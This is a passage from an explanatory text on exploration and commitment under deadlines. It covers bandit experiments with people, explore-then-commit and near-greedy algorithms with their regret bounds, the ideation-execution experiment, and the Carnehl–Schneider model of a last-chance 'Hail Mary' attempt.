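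Compared with the best policy, the students who drew tickets in 2021 chose worse-looking boxes more often but were less likely to pick the box that really was best. When two boxes look equally good and more draws remain, the best policy chooses the box with fewer draws so far, because trying it gives more information. In the two-box problems, students chose that box less than 20 percent of the time when it was not the one they had just used. Counting how often people choose a worse-looking option would therefore overstate how much these students cared about information.

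*Human and Optimal Exploration and Exploitation in Bandit Problems* (Zhang, Lee and Munro, 2009) examines when people stop exploring. Ten people each played 300 bandit problems of either 8 or 16 choices between two options. When one option had both more successes and more failures than the other, the researchers called choosing the less-tried option "searching" and choosing the more-tried option "standing". Their statistical model allowed people to switch between the two any number of times, but most people searched at first, switched to standing once and did not go back, which is roughly what the best policy does.

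People varied a good deal in when they switched. One person searched for much longer than most of the others in every condition. Another switched at about the same trial in every condition, whether the problem had 8 choices or 16, and so seems to have ignored the deadline.

The best time to switch also depended on how common good options were. In the 8-choice problems, the best policy changed from searching to standing at about the fifth trial when good options were plentiful, the fourth when conditions were neutral and the third when good options were scarce. This is partly because searching does not always lower the immediate chance of success. Suppose one option has succeeded twice in three tries and the other is untried. Where good options are plentiful, both have an expected success rate of two-thirds. Where they are scarce, the expected rates are 44 percent for the familiar option and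 33 percent for the new one. A person may therefore search for longer where good options are plentiful because new options are more likely to succeed there, without considering what the search will teach them.

### Planning or a simple rule

People might explore less near the end without planning at all, but the simple rule of repeating a choice after a success and changing it after a failure does not produce a lasting decline in switching. Suppose a doctor applies this rule to the two treatments from the first section, one of which cures 75 percent of patients and the other 25 percent. From the second patient onward, the doctor has a 75 percent chance of using the better treatment, so the expected cure rate is 62.5 percent. The best policy achieves 74 percent over 100 patients. The doctor also keeps switching after an average of 37.5 percent of patients, however few remain.

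The students in the 2021 experiment did not follow it strictly. They often stayed with a box after a blue ticket and sometimes left one after a red ticket, which the best policy never does in these problems. They also switched less as a problem went on, even after the same result. But they reacted too strongly to the latest ticket. After a blue one, they were more likely to switch than the full record of tickets could explain.

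The researchers described the students' choices better by combining two tendencies. The students favoured boxes that had paid well so far, and they also preferred the box they had just used. Models with both features fit best for 164 of the 215 students, and for 43 of 59 in a new group that played 18-draw problems in July 2024. A person who chooses this way tends to switch less as the difference between the boxes' records becomes clearer. The choice doesn't depend on the deadline, so the person would behave the same way with two draws left as with twenty.

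However, a rule based only on past results cannot explain how students behaved in the horizon task. By the first free choice, they had seen comparable results in long and short games, so the difference in their behaviour must come from the number of choices ahead. They may have followed a rule of thumb, such as trying the less familiar machine first in a long game, rather than working out what the information was worth. They had plenty of time to learn such a rule over 320 games. It would also fit the behaviour in Wang and colleagues' simpler task, where students explored more in longer games but how much longer the games were made little difference.

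Differences in design may also explain why an effect appeared in the horizon task but not in the 2021 experiment. In the horizon task, each student played both long and short games and could see at the start how many plays there would be. In the 2021 experiment, each student faced only one type of ending for all 30 problems, so there was no contrast with another type to draw attention to it.

Some evidence suggests that people think about later payoffs when they explore. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compared people's choices in the horizon task with how heavily they discount later rewards. If people explore because they expect to use the information, their directed exploration should depend on how much they care about later rewards, and the two were related. Random exploration showed no such relationship, so it may depend less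 on thinking about the future. However, a correlation across people cannot show what any of them was calculating during the game.

Nussenbaum (2024) designed a more direct test. Players try to pick the largest apples from two trees. They are told which tree to use for the first four picks, then choose freely for one or four more. In some blocks they see only the apple they picked. In others they also see the apple they would have got from the other tree, so they learn the same amount whichever tree they choose. In those blocks, people who explore for information should have no reason to choose the less familiar tree more often in long games than in short ones. If they still did, they would probably be following a habit of trying unfamiliar things when there is plenty of time.

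The dictated plays that make all these comparisons possible may also change how much people explore. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, rats were more likely to try the other feeder when a light had directed them to the first one than when they had chosen it themselves. They also found the better feeder more often overall after making their own first choice. If people react the same way, the horizon task may overstate how much they would explore if they made every choice themselves, even if it correctly shows that they explore less when fewer choices remain.

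## When to stop learning and commit

A retailer has two page layouts for its website and one month to earn as much as it can. It could show each layout to half its visitors for the first week and then use the more profitable one for the rest of the month. Or it could send more and more visitors to the layout that seems more profitable while still occasionally showing the other.

Either way the retailer explores less as the month goes on, but it commits only under the first plan. Committing means settling on one option for all the remaining time, so later learning doesn't change the choice. The two plans differ most if the favoured layout starts doing worse than expected in the third week, because a retailer that has been adjusting gradually can go back to the other layout, while one that has committed keeps its choice.

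Some of the best plans in the earlier sections end in commitment. The traveller who settles on a restaurant and the doctor who gives up on a new drug lose nothing by committing, because they have nothing more to learn from an option they already know. When both options are uncertain and each result is partly luck, commitment has a disadvantage, because the person can no longer switch if later results show that the chosen option was the wrong one.

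People often accept that drawback because switching is disruptive. Bui and colleagues give the example of an online shop's recommendation system. Engineers can test several versions on customers, but eventually they have to leave one in place because the software needs to be stable and customers expect consistency.

### Measuring what ignorance costs

Researchers compare plans by their regret, which Seldin (2026) describes in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* as a comparison with the best rule in hindsight. In a bandit problem, regret is the expected total reward from using the best option every time, minus the expected total reward from the plan.

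Let T be the total number of choices a person will make and Δ the difference between two options' average payoffs. Each use of the worse option loses Δ on average, so regret equals Δ times the expected number of times the person uses it. If the options pay 1.0 and 0.5 on average and a plan uses the worse one an average of 20 times in 100 choices, its regret is 10. Picking one option at random and using it for all 100 choices has a regret of 25.

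Nobody can calculate their own regret while choosing, because that would require knowing the true averages. Regret is a way to judge a plan from outside the decision.

### Testing each option m times

The simplest plan with a commitment is explore-then-commit. The person tries each of two options m times, then uses the one with the higher average payoff for the remaining T − 2m choices. The textbook chapter *The Explore-Then-Commit Algorithm* credits Anscombe's 1963 article on medical trials with largely solving the problem for normally distributed payoffs.

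Under this plan, the person loses mΔ during the test by using the worse option m times. After the test, the person may settle on the worse option and lose Δ in each remaining choice.

Suppose each payoff varies around its option's average with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two averages of m trials then has a standard deviation of √(2/m), so it becomes more reliable as m grows. The chance that the worse option comes out ahead is at most e^(−mΔ²/4). Treating the remaining T − 2m choices as T for simplicity, regret is at most

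mΔ + TΔe^(−mΔ²/4).

One more trial of each option adds Δ to the first term and reduces the second by a fraction of about Δ²/4. Testing should stop when these are equal, that is, when TΔe^(−mΔ²/4) × Δ²/4 = Δ. Solving for m gives the usual choice:

m = (4/Δ²) ln(TΔ²/4),

rounded up, with a minimum of one trial each. Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 2.3 whenever T is multiplied by ten. With Δ = 0.5, the person should therefore try each option 30 times if T is 100 and 104 times if T is 10,000. Every tenfold increase in the horizon adds about 37 trials per option. A longer horizon justifies more learning in total but a much smaller share of the time.

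This formula calls for more trials than needed because it minimises an upper limit on regret rather than regret itself. With 30 trials of each option, the limit on the chance of a wrong choice is 15 percent, but the actual chance with normally distributed payoffs is 2.6 percent. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives a more accurate formula for such payoffs. The table compares the two formulas at Δ = 0.5.

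| Choices (T) | Trials per option, usual formula | Share of time spent testing | Trials per option, sharper formula | Share of time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 60% | 12 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 13% | 39 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 104 | 2% | 71 | 1% |

The difference is proportionally largest when time is short. With 100 choices, testing each option 12 times leads to a regret of about 10, and testing each 30 times leads to about 16. The shorter test picks the wrong option 11 percent of the time, but too few choices remain afterwards to justify a longer test.

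The more serious difficulty is that m depends on Δ, and finding Δ is usually the reason for running the test. With 1,000 choices, the usual formula gives 23 trials of each option if Δ is 1, 67 if it is 0.5 and 367 if it is 0.1. If Δ is 0.05, it gives only one, because telling the options apart would take so long that picking almost at random is better. A planner who knows only that the difference is small cannot tell whether to spend most of the time testing or almost none.

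### Letting the results decide when to switch

A person who fixes m in advance continues the test even when one option is far ahead, and stops on schedule even when the two are level. It is better to choose when to stop based on the results so far. Garivier and colleagues analysed a rule that does this, based on the statistician Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests in the 1940s. The person alternates between the options and commits once one option's total payoff is ahead by ln(TΔ²)/Δ.

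With Δ = 0.5 and 10,000 choices, the required lead is 15.6. The better option's lead grows by 0.5 per pair of trials on average, so the test usually ends after a little over 30 pairs, compared with 71 under the best fixed schedule. It can run much longer when the results are close.

This rule still requires knowing Δ. Another rule, which works without it, ends the test once the two averages differ by more than a margin that narrows as trials accumulate. With 1,000 choices, the margin is 1.25 after ten pairs and 0.25 after a hundred. It narrows partly because more trials make the averages more reliable and partly because fewer choices remain for a mistake to affect.

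Even the best rule of this kind does worse than never committing. Garivier and colleagues proved that, in the long run, regret under each kind of plan must grow with the horizon T as ln T/Δ times the number in the table.

| Plan | If Δ is known | If Δ is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Switch date fixed in advance | 4 | No workable plan |
| Switch date depends on results | 1 | 4 |
| No commitment | 1/2 | 2 |

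Commitment doubles regret because a person who cannot go back must be almost certain before choosing. Someone who can still switch can act on weaker evidence, because if they favour the worse option, they will keep seeing its results and eventually switch back.

These ratios describe very long horizons. Garivier and colleagues also ran simulations with Δ = 0.2 and horizons from 50 to 50,000, repeating each 400,000 times. For rules that know Δ, their estimates imply that making the horizon ten times longer adds about 42 to regret if the switch date is fixed, 12 if it depends on results, and 9 if the rule never commits. Most of the reduction therefore came from basing the switch date on results, and comparatively little came from removing the commitment.

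A rule that never commits can do better or worse than one that does, depending on what the planner knows. The textbook chapter compares explore-then-commit with UCB, which adds a growing bonus to neglected options, over 1,000 choices. Explore-then-commit has slightly lower regret when the planner knows Δ and chooses m perfectly, but UCB usually does better when the planner has to choose m without knowing Δ.

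### When someone has to commit

In the committing bandit problem, a person can try any option for the first N periods and must use a single option for the remaining T − N. Bui and colleagues assume that each payoff during the test counts for only a fraction of its normal value, because someone who could keep testing without a penalty would never gain from being forced to commit.

They found that the test should last for a number of periods proportional to ln T, where T is the length of the horizon, because each extra trial reduces the chance of a wrong choice by a roughly constant percentage, while the loss from a wrong choice grows in proportion to T. If the horizon becomes ten times longer, a fixed number of extra trials makes a mistake ten times less likely, which offsets the larger loss.

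A test whose length is proportional to ln T can still be very long. In the plan that Bui and colleagues analysed, each option gets ln T/Δ² trials, where Δ is here the gap between the best option and the second best. Their simulations had 20 options and a gap of 0.02. With those values and a horizon of a million periods, each option would need 34,539 trials, and the test would take up 69 percent of the periods.

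Bui and colleagues were also surprised to find that, when the person already knew the gap, being able to decide during the test when to stop did not improve their guarantee. They suspected that no plan could improve on it. Garivier and colleagues later showed a fourfold improvement for two options with normally distributed payoffs and no charge for testing. The flexible plan also did better in simulations by Bui and colleagues, where it could drop poor options long before the fixed test would have ended. When the gap was unknown, they could find no good plan with a fixed date, but a flexible one still achieved regret of the same order.

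### Staying close to the best option so far

The opposite approach is to be greedy, which means always choosing the option with the best record so far. A greedy person never plans to explore or commit, but can end up committed to one option by accident.

Suppose two treatments succeed 70 percent and 50 percent of the time, and a doctor tries each once. There is a 15 percent chance that the better treatment fails and the worse one succeeds. A greedy doctor, who always uses the treatment with the higher observed success rate, will then use the worse one forever, because its rate can never fall to zero. This mistake loses 0.2 successes per patient, or 0.03 when averaged over all outcomes of the first two trials. That average loss adds up to 0.3 successes over ten patients, which is hardly worth preventing, but 30 over 1,000 patients.

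Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that much of the theory puts too much weight on eliminating the risk of settling permanently on an inferior option. Methods designed for endless horizons keep exploring so that this risk approaches zero. Over a limited horizon, accepting a small risk can lose less reward than continuing to explore.

Their rule is almost greedy. It adds imaginary successes to each option's real results and always chooses the option with the highest combined success rate. Suppose a doctor credits each treatment with three successes in three imaginary trials. If the better treatment then fails its first real trial and the worse one succeeds, the better one has three successes in four, or 0.75, and the worse one has four in four. If the worse treatment then fails twice, its score drops to four in six, or 0.67, and the doctor returns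 to the better one.

Zhou and colleagues divide the regret of this rule into the loss from learning and the loss from wrong commitment. The loss from learning is the payoff a person misses before giving up on the worse options. It rises with the weight of the imaginary record, because a person then takes longer to reject a poor option, but it does not depend on T. The loss from wrong commitment is the probability of settling on a worse option, multiplied by the loss per choice and by T. That probability falls exponentially as the record gets heavier, so a longer horizon justifies a heavier record, though the weight needs to grow only slowly with T.

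When the horizon is short enough, the best weight is zero and the person should be purely greedy. For two options, Zhou and colleagues' formula puts this limit at p(1 − p)/Δ² choices, where p is the better option's success rate and Δ is the difference between the two rates. With success rates of 70 and 50 percent, the limit is about five choices. With rates of 52 and 50 percent, it is more than 600, because choosing the wrong option makes little difference. The formula is an approximation that works best with heavy imaginary records, so these limits are rough.

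Zhou and colleagues tested the rule against thirteen established methods, with two or five options and between 600 and 1,600 choices per option. They averaged each of their 24 comparisons over 100 sets of success rates, repeating each set 5,000 times. A version of their rule that was given the horizon and estimated the success rates as it went along had the lowest regret in every comparison, on average 13.5 percent lower than that of the strongest established method. Regret was 10.2 percent lower for a version that was not given the horizon.

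The table gives average regret for two of the comparisons, in which any success rate between 1 and 99 percent was equally likely.

| Method | 2 options, 1,200 choices | 5 options, 3,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Near-greedy, horizon known | 4.1 | 17.2 |
| Strongest established method | 4.8 | 19.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Explore-then-commit | 25.2 | 128 |
| Purely greedy | 42.5 | 132 |

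Explore-then-commit and the purely greedy rule do badly for opposite reasons. In this test, explore-then-commit chose m from the horizon alone, so with two options it tried each one 72 times. Two success rates drawn at random differ by about 0.33 on average, so trying the worse option 72 times adds about 23.5 to regret. Almost all of this plan's regret therefore came from learning for too long. The greedy rule did very little learning, and most of its regret came from settling on the wrong option.

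The gains over the strongest methods are modest, and over horizons this long they come from being nearly but not fully greedy. Several established methods, including explore-then-commit, also used the horizon but had higher regret. The rule did better by using the horizon to decide how much evidence to require before giving up on an option. It also took at least 98.8 percent less time to compute than the strongest competitor in each comparison.

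### Learning for one final choice

When trials are free and only the choice made at the deadline counts, a person loses nothing by exploring until then, and each extra trial might correct a mistake. Suppose someone has 100 trials to divide between two options whose average results differ by 0.5, again with a standard deviation of 1. The worse option looks better 11 percent of the time after 12 trials of each, but only 0.6 percent of the time after 50 of each.

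The aim also affects which option to try. Someone who earns payoffs during the test should favour the option that looks best, but will then learn little about the others. Bui and colleagues cite a known result that if a rule keeps losses during the test very low, the chance of a wrong final choice falls much more slowly than with equal testing.

Engineers with a fixed release date face a mixture of the two problems. If customers will use the product for a very long time after release, results during the test hardly matter and the engineers should concentrate on learning. If the period after release is shorter, they should also favour the better designs during the test. In the model by Bui and colleagues, the period after release needed to make learning alone the best choice grows exponentially with the length of the test.

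Research before a final choice usually takes time, money or effort. Austen-Smith and Martinelli assume that each alternative is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). A period of research brings good or bad news about one alternative, and the news can be wrong. They prove that having more time left never makes research less worthwhile, so any beliefs that justify research with one period left also justify it with two or more.

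A family choosing between two houses shows why extra time can matter. The family thinks house A has a 0.6 probability of being good and house B 0.4. A visit gives the right impression 70 percent of the time and subtracts 0.002 from the payoff. Each period of delay reduces the value of the final choice by 2 percent.

If the family has time for one visit, it should buy house A immediately. A good impression of A would not change the decision. A bad one would lower A's probability to 0.39, so the family would buy B at 0.40, a gain of only 0.01. Including the delay and the cost, visiting first is worth 0.590, compared with 0.6 for buying A now.

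With time for two visits, the family should visit A first. A good impression raises its probability to 0.78, and the family buys it. After a bad one, the two houses look almost equally good, which is when another visit is most useful. That second visit is worth 0.479, compared with 0.40 for buying B immediately. The whole plan is now worth 0.626, so the first visit is worthwhile because it can lead to a second.

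When the family can make two visits and its beliefs about the two houses differ enough, the one it should visit first depends on how promising the houses look overall. A fairly optimistic family should start with its favourite and stop if the news is good. A pessimistic family may do better to start with its second choice and stop if the news is bad, because bad news is then more likely and stopping spares it a second visit.

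Austen-Smith and Martinelli also calculated the best plans for three alternatives and three periods of research, using the same costs and accuracy as in the house example. If all combinations of starting beliefs are equally likely, the person should choose immediately in 51 percent of cases. In 44 percent, the best plan could use all three periods, so when research is worthwhile at all, it usually has some chance of continuing until the deadline.

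### From ideas to execution

In these models, the person can act on a decision immediately. But a designer who settles on an idea still has to build it, so they must stop looking for ideas while there is enough time left to do that. *Ideation–Execution Transition in Product Development* (Kagan, Leider and Lovejoy, 2018) examines how to divide limited time between finding an idea and building it, and who should decide when to move on.

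In one experiment, 118 people at the University of Michigan had 20 minutes to build a structure from ten playing cards and ten paper clips. The structure had to be as tall as possible and hold up to 16 quarters. Only the final structure counted toward the payoff, which was the value of the coins in dollars times the height in inches, divided by three. A six-inch structure holding all 16 quarters earned $8.

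Participants had plenty of material to experiment with in the first stage, but only one set of ten cards and ten clips in the second. The researchers made three groups switch after 5, 10 and 15 minutes respectively, and let a fourth group choose when to switch. Each group had 24 to 33 people.

| Switch to execution | Average payoff | No valid structure | Average payoff among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
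| After 5 minutes | $5.17 | 4% | $5.39 |
| After 10 minutes | $6.28 | 13% | $7.24 |
| After 15 minutes | $5.38 | 23% | $6.95 |
| When the participant chose | $3.39 | 33% | $5.08 |

Average payoffs in the three groups with an imposed switch did not differ significantly, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. Failures became more common as the switch came later, a trend that would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Those who succeeded after a later switch tended to earn more than those who had switched after five minutes. More time for ideas therefore seems to have made the result riskier without clearly raising the average payoff.

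The timing of the official switch may also have mattered little because participants did not settle on an idea at that point. Kagan and colleagues recorded the sessions on video and noted when each person started building their last new idea. The average was 6 minutes 22 seconds in the group that switched after 5 minutes and 8 minutes 5 seconds in the group that switched after 15, a difference of less than two minutes.

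The clearest result was that people who chose their own schedule did poorly, earning $3.39 on average, compared with $5.64 for the other three groups combined. A perfect planner could not do worse by having this choice, because they could copy any of the imposed schedules or use what they had learned to improve on it. In explore-then-commit theory, a flexible switch has the same advantage.

Poor timing explains only part of the loss. People who chose when to switch did so after 10.7 minutes on average, close to the middle schedule, which had the highest average payoff. Those who switched later earned less, though this could be partly because people whose designs were failing put off the switch. But even among people who switched at the tenth minute, those with an imposed switch earned an estimated $2.49 more than those who chose it.

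The videos suggest that late testing is another reason for the difference in payoffs. People who chose when to switch ran their first test of a structure with coins almost three minutes later than the others, and late testers earned less. This delay accounted for about a third of the difference. The number of ideas people tried was not related to their payoff.

Kagan and colleagues then ran three more versions in which participants still chose when to switch. In one they encouraged early building, in another they asked people to set the switching time before starting, and in the third they required a working result before anyone could move on. Encouragement prevented the delays in building and testing, but the researchers concluded that the main problem was the lack of a clear boundary between exploring and delivering, and that requiring a concrete result before the switch could correct it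 without an imposed date.

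## The last direct attempt when a new idea needs time to pay off

A designer who stops looking for ideas in good time usually has something to build. Other people still have no new idea when it is too late to carry one out. They may be able to work only on an old idea they have come to doubt.

Suppose a chemist must make a compound before a grant ends. The chemist has one method and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, each day of work on it has a 10 percent chance of producing the compound, and if not, it will never work. The chemist can instead spend any day searching for another method, with a 10 percent chance of finding one that day. The new method is certain to work but takes exactly 14 days to carry out.

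With 15 days left, a day of searching has a 10 percent chance of leading to the compound in time, while a day on the old method has a 2 percent chance. With 14 days left, searching is worthless, because a method found that day would produce the compound a day late. The old method still has a 2 percent chance of working that day and about a 15 percent chance over the 14 days. The chemist should search until 14 days remain and then work on the old method until the deadline.

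The old method looks no more promising to the chemist on the later day than on the earlier one. Working on it is a last-chance gamble, but unlike the last-period gamble in the one-trial example, it is not an error, because the chemist has no safe option that would yield anything before the deadline. Starting on it sooner would have been a mistake, since a day of searching had five times the chance of leading to the compound that a day on the old method had. If a new method took only five days to carry out, the chemist should search for nine days longer, and the last attempt would succeed about 8 percent of the time.

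### A doubtful idea and a slow alternative

Real projects rarely take a fixed number of days. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2023) analyse the same choice when the chance of finishing a new idea falls gradually as the deadline approaches.

In the model, a person has until time T to solve a problem. A solution is worth B and ends the work. At each moment the person can either work on the idea already in hand, called a direct attempt, or search for an alternative. Either activity costs c per unit of time.

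The person believes with probability p that the idea in hand is good. If it is, a direct attempt succeeds at a hazard rate of λ, the chance of success per unit of time given no success so far. A hazard rate of 1 means a 63 percent chance of success within one unit of time and an 86 percent chance within two. If the idea is bad, the attempt never succeeds.

A person who is searching finds an alternative at a hazard rate of μ, but still has to turn it into a result. V(τ) is the expected payoff from finding an alternative with time τ remaining, minus the cost of the further work. It is zero at the deadline and rises with τ, quickly at first and then more slowly.

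With the chemist's fixed delay, V would stay constant until 14 days remained and then drop to zero. Carnehl and Schneider assume a gradual decline instead, because more time allows a person to recover from more setbacks. In the version used below, the alternative is certain to be sound, but the time needed to convert it is random, with a hazard rate of ν. The chance of finishing in time is then 1 − e^(−ντ), and V(τ) is that chance multiplied by B − c/ν.

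Unsuccessful work on the idea in hand makes the person more pessimistic about it. After spending time a on it, the belief falls from p to

pe^(−λa) / (pe^(−λa) + 1 − p).

With λ = 1, one unit of unsuccessful work lowers a belief of 0.75 in the old idea to 0.52. Searching leaves this belief unchanged because it reveals nothing about the old idea. But the value of finding an alternative falls as time passes, whether the person works on the old idea or searches. In the earlier bandit problems, by contrast, an unused restaurant or slot machine kept offering the same payoff at each visit.

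### The switch when work costs nothing

The clearest case has no effort cost and an alternative that, with unlimited time, would be worth as much as a direct solution. Carnehl and Schneider prove in their Proposition 2 that the person should then either make the direct attempt throughout or search first and switch to the attempt later. The switch comes when the remaining time τ satisfies

p = μV(τ) / (B[μ + (λ − μ)e^(−λτ)]).

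If more than one value of τ fits, the smallest is correct. If no value fits because the deadline is too close, the person should not search at all.

Setting all three hazard rates to 1 makes V(τ) = B(1 − e^(−τ)). The condition then reduces to p = 1 − e^(−τ), which gives a simple switching time:

τ = −ln(1 − p).

To check this, we can ask whether a person with time τ left should search for a further short time h before switching permanently to the direct attempt. The search finds an alternative with probability h, which the person can then finish in time with probability 1 − e^(−τ). But pursuing it means giving up the direct attempt, which would have succeeded with probability p(1 − e^(−τ)). The net gain from searching is therefore h(1 − p)(1 − e^(−τ)).

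The extra search also shortens the direct attempt by h, which lowers its chance of success by hpe^(−τ). The gain equals the loss when e^(−τ) = 1 − p. At that point, the chance of finishing a newly found alternative has fallen to p, the chance that the old idea is good.

The last attempt succeeds if the idea is good and the solution arrives in the remaining time. At the switch, each has probability p, so the attempt succeeds with probability p². The table, calculated from Proposition 2, compares this with the chance of succeeding by searching until the end.

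| Belief in the old idea (p) | Time left at the switch | Success from the last attempt | Success from continuing to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 56% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 4% | 2% |

With p = 0.2, the last direct attempt has a 4% chance of success, which is still almost twice the chance from further searching. A person with less confidence in the old idea returns to it later, but should do so eventually unless it has no chance of working.

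The timing also depends on how quickly a person can find and finish an alternative. At p = 0.5, doubling the rate at which search succeeds shortens the last attempt from 0.69 to 0.41. Doubling the average conversion time instead, with search at its original rate, lengthens it from 0.69 to 1.39.

Someone who dislikes risk would switch at the same moment as someone who enjoys it. Effort is free, so both routes end in either the prize, B, or nothing. The person chooses the route with the better chance of B because it has the highest expected payoff, regardless of how widely its outcomes are spread.

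When the person starts with plenty of time, the last direct attempt may add very little to the chance of success, because they will probably have found an alternative by then. With p = 0.2 and a deadline of 3, the best plan succeeds 80.2 percent of the time, compared with 80.1 percent for searching until the end. With p = 0.75, the last attempt adds more, raising the chance of success from 80 to 83 percent.

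Carnehl and Schneider call the final attempt a "Hail Mary", after a 50-yard pass that quarterback Roger Staubach threw in the last seconds of a 1975 American football game. The name fits the attempt's timing better than its motive, because nobody in their model is losing to an opponent.

### Why a person might also start with the old idea

Because effort reduces the payoff, the person has a reason to try the idea in hand at the beginning as well. If it works, the person can skip both the search and the conversion. The expected payoff is B times the probability of a solution, minus c times the expected time spent working, so a plan that finishes sooner can be better even if it is slightly less likely to succeed.

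This reason is easiest to see without a deadline. Proposition 1 of Carnehl and Schneider covers a person with unlimited time, who should either search from the start or make a direct attempt first and then switch permanently to searching. The attempt is worthwhile while the belief is at least

p̂ = (c/λ) / (B − V(∞) + c/μ),

where V(∞) is the value of finding an alternative with unlimited time to convert it.

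The numerical case has B = 5, p = 3/4, c = 1/2, λ = 3/4 and μ = 1. Conversion also has a hazard rate of 1, so V(τ) = 4.5(1 − e^(−τ)). With unlimited time, finding an alternative and converting it takes two units of work on average and costs 1, which leaves an expected payoff of 4. A direct solution yields 5, which is 1 more than that. Each unit of time on the direct attempt costs 0.5 and brings a solution at an expected rate of 0.75p, so the attempt is worth continuing until p falls from 3/4 to 2/3, which takes 0.54 units of time.

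With a deadline, the person may have a reason to make a direct attempt both at the beginning and at the end. Proposition 3 states that, until either activity produces something, the best plan has one of these forms:

- a direct attempt throughout;
- a search, followed by a direct attempt;
- a direct attempt, followed by a search and then another direct attempt.

The forms that include a search apply only while the search finds nothing. Carnehl and Schneider assume that a person who finds an alternative abandons the old idea for good, perhaps because the alternative is much more promising or switching back would be costly.

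The table applies their formulas to the numerical case with several deadlines, including the two that Carnehl and Schneider use, 1.9 and 4.

| Deadline (T) | Opening attempt | Search | Last attempt | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 1 | 39.6% |
| 1.9 | None | 0.7 | 1.2 | 62.0% |
| 4 | None | 2.8 | 1.2 | 91.5% |
| 6 | 0.27 | 4.68 | 1.05 | 98.2% |

If the deadline is 1.2 or less, the person should never search. If it is between 1.2 and about 4.75, they should search from the start until 1.2 is left, then begin the last attempt. An opening attempt is worthwhile only if the deadline is longer than about 4.75.

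In this case, the last direct attempt succeeds 45 percent of the time if the person reaches it without having found an alternative. The person reaches it without one half the time when the deadline is 1.9, but only 6 percent of the time when the deadline is 4.

With a deadline of 6, the person gives up on the old idea when their belief in it has fallen to 0.71 and returns to it 4.68 units of time later. Their belief is still 0.71, because the search for a new idea has produced no evidence about the old one. They return only because too little time remains for a new idea to be worth looking for.

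### Why search happens in one block

After a person stops searching to work on the old idea, each failure makes them more pessimistic about it, which could make them want to search again. But an alternative also becomes less valuable over the same period, so whether they should resume searching depends on which loses value faster.

Carnehl and Schneider describe how the preference for searching changes as the time remaining increases. When the person is indifferent between the two activities, a little more time makes search more attractive if this sum is positive:

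μV′(τ) + μλp(V(τ) − B) + (μ − λp)c.

The first term is the deadline effect. V′(τ) is how much a little more time adds to the value of an alternative. This term is always positive and is largest near the deadline, where extra time raises the chance of finishing the most.

The middle term compares what the person gains from succeeding at each activity. If a direct solution is worth more than a newly found alternative, the term is negative, so extra time makes the direct attempt more attractive. The last term compares how much effort each activity needs. It is positive when search produces an alternative faster than the direct attempt is expected to produce a solution.

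In the numerical case, with 1.2 units of time left and a belief of 0.75, the three terms are 1.355, −1.044 and 0.219. They add up to 0.530, mainly because of the strong deadline effect. With 5 units left, the terms are 0.030, −0.298 and 0.219, which add up to −0.049. The deadline hardly matters here, and the saving from a quick direct solution slightly outweighs the advantage of search.

These effects explain the order of the best plan. A person who makes a direct attempt and intends to search afterwards must have enough time left that the deadline is not a serious concern. It was even less of a concern earlier, when the person had more time, so it could not have been a reason to leave an earlier search. Once the deadline does make the person stop searching, it becomes a stronger reason not to search as time passes.

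This argument requires the deadline effect to grow quickly enough as time runs out. Carnehl and Schneider assume that its proportional growth rate, −V″(τ)/V′(τ), is at least λp, where p is the belief at the start. When conversion has a constant hazard rate ν, this growth rate equals ν, so conversion must be at least as fast as the expected rate of success from a direct attempt at the start. The condition holds in the numerical case, where ν = 1 and λp = 0.56.

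During the final attempt, each failure still lowers the person's belief in the old idea. But a new search is no longer worthwhile, however many failures follow, so the person is committed to the old idea. In an opening attempt, the person uses failures to decide when to start searching.

### False starts

Proposition 5 concerns a person whose plan has all three stages and who would be certain to succeed eventually with any alternative they found. Moving the opening direct attempt to the end would raise this person's chance of solving the problem before the deadline. A direct solution works immediately, so finding it late is as good as finding it early. An alternative takes time to convert into a solution, so it is more likely to succeed before the deadline if the person finds it early.

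For a deadline of 4 and a belief of 0.9, Carnehl and Schneider's formulas give a best plan with an opening attempt of 0.74, a search of 1.59 and a last attempt of 1.67. The table shows the trade-off by comparing this plan with one that has the same amount of searching but leaves all the direct work until after the search.

| Plan | Chance of a solution | Expected time worked | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
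| Attempt, search, attempt | 91.2% | 1.66 | 3.73 |
| Search, then attempt | 92.0% | 1.82 | 3.69 |

The opening attempt lowers the chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points, or 0.04 in expected prize money, but it saves 0.15 units of work, worth about 0.08. The person should accept the lower chance of success if the saved work is worth that much, but both differences are small.

A better initial idea can reduce the chance of success. With the same deadline and a belief of 0.75, the person searches from the start and solves the problem 91.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than with a belief of 0.9. The person with a belief of 0.9 is still better off overall, because they expect to work for 1.66 units of time instead of 1.88.

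Carnehl and Schneider use this result to explain why entrepreneurs often launch a first product before finding out what customers want, which Eisenmann called a false start in *Harvard Business Review* in 2021. For example, Sunil Nagaraj, the founder of Triangulate, admitted after the start-up failed that he had rushed to launch its platform, Wings, without first checking whether the market needed a better matching engine.

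Eisenmann presents false starts as one of the main reasons start-ups fail, and Nagaraj regarded his own as a mistake. In the model, a false start is the best choice for someone who finds work burdensome. These accounts are compatible if the burden is partly a founder's impatience to get things done. An investor who doesn't share that impatience would rather the founder search early, and may set a shorter deadline to encourage this. But a failed launch is poor evidence of whether the attempt was a mistake, because a sensible early attempt also fails much of the time. In the example with a belief of 0.9, the opening attempt fails 62 percent of the time.

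The evidence that entrepreneurs follow such a plan is also indirect. Carnehl and Schneider cite a 2020 study by Kirtley and O'Mahony, which found that time pressure and beliefs about the original idea influence when entrepreneurs prepare to change strategy. This finding fits the model but doesn't show that entrepreneurs return to old ideas when too little time remains to develop new ones.

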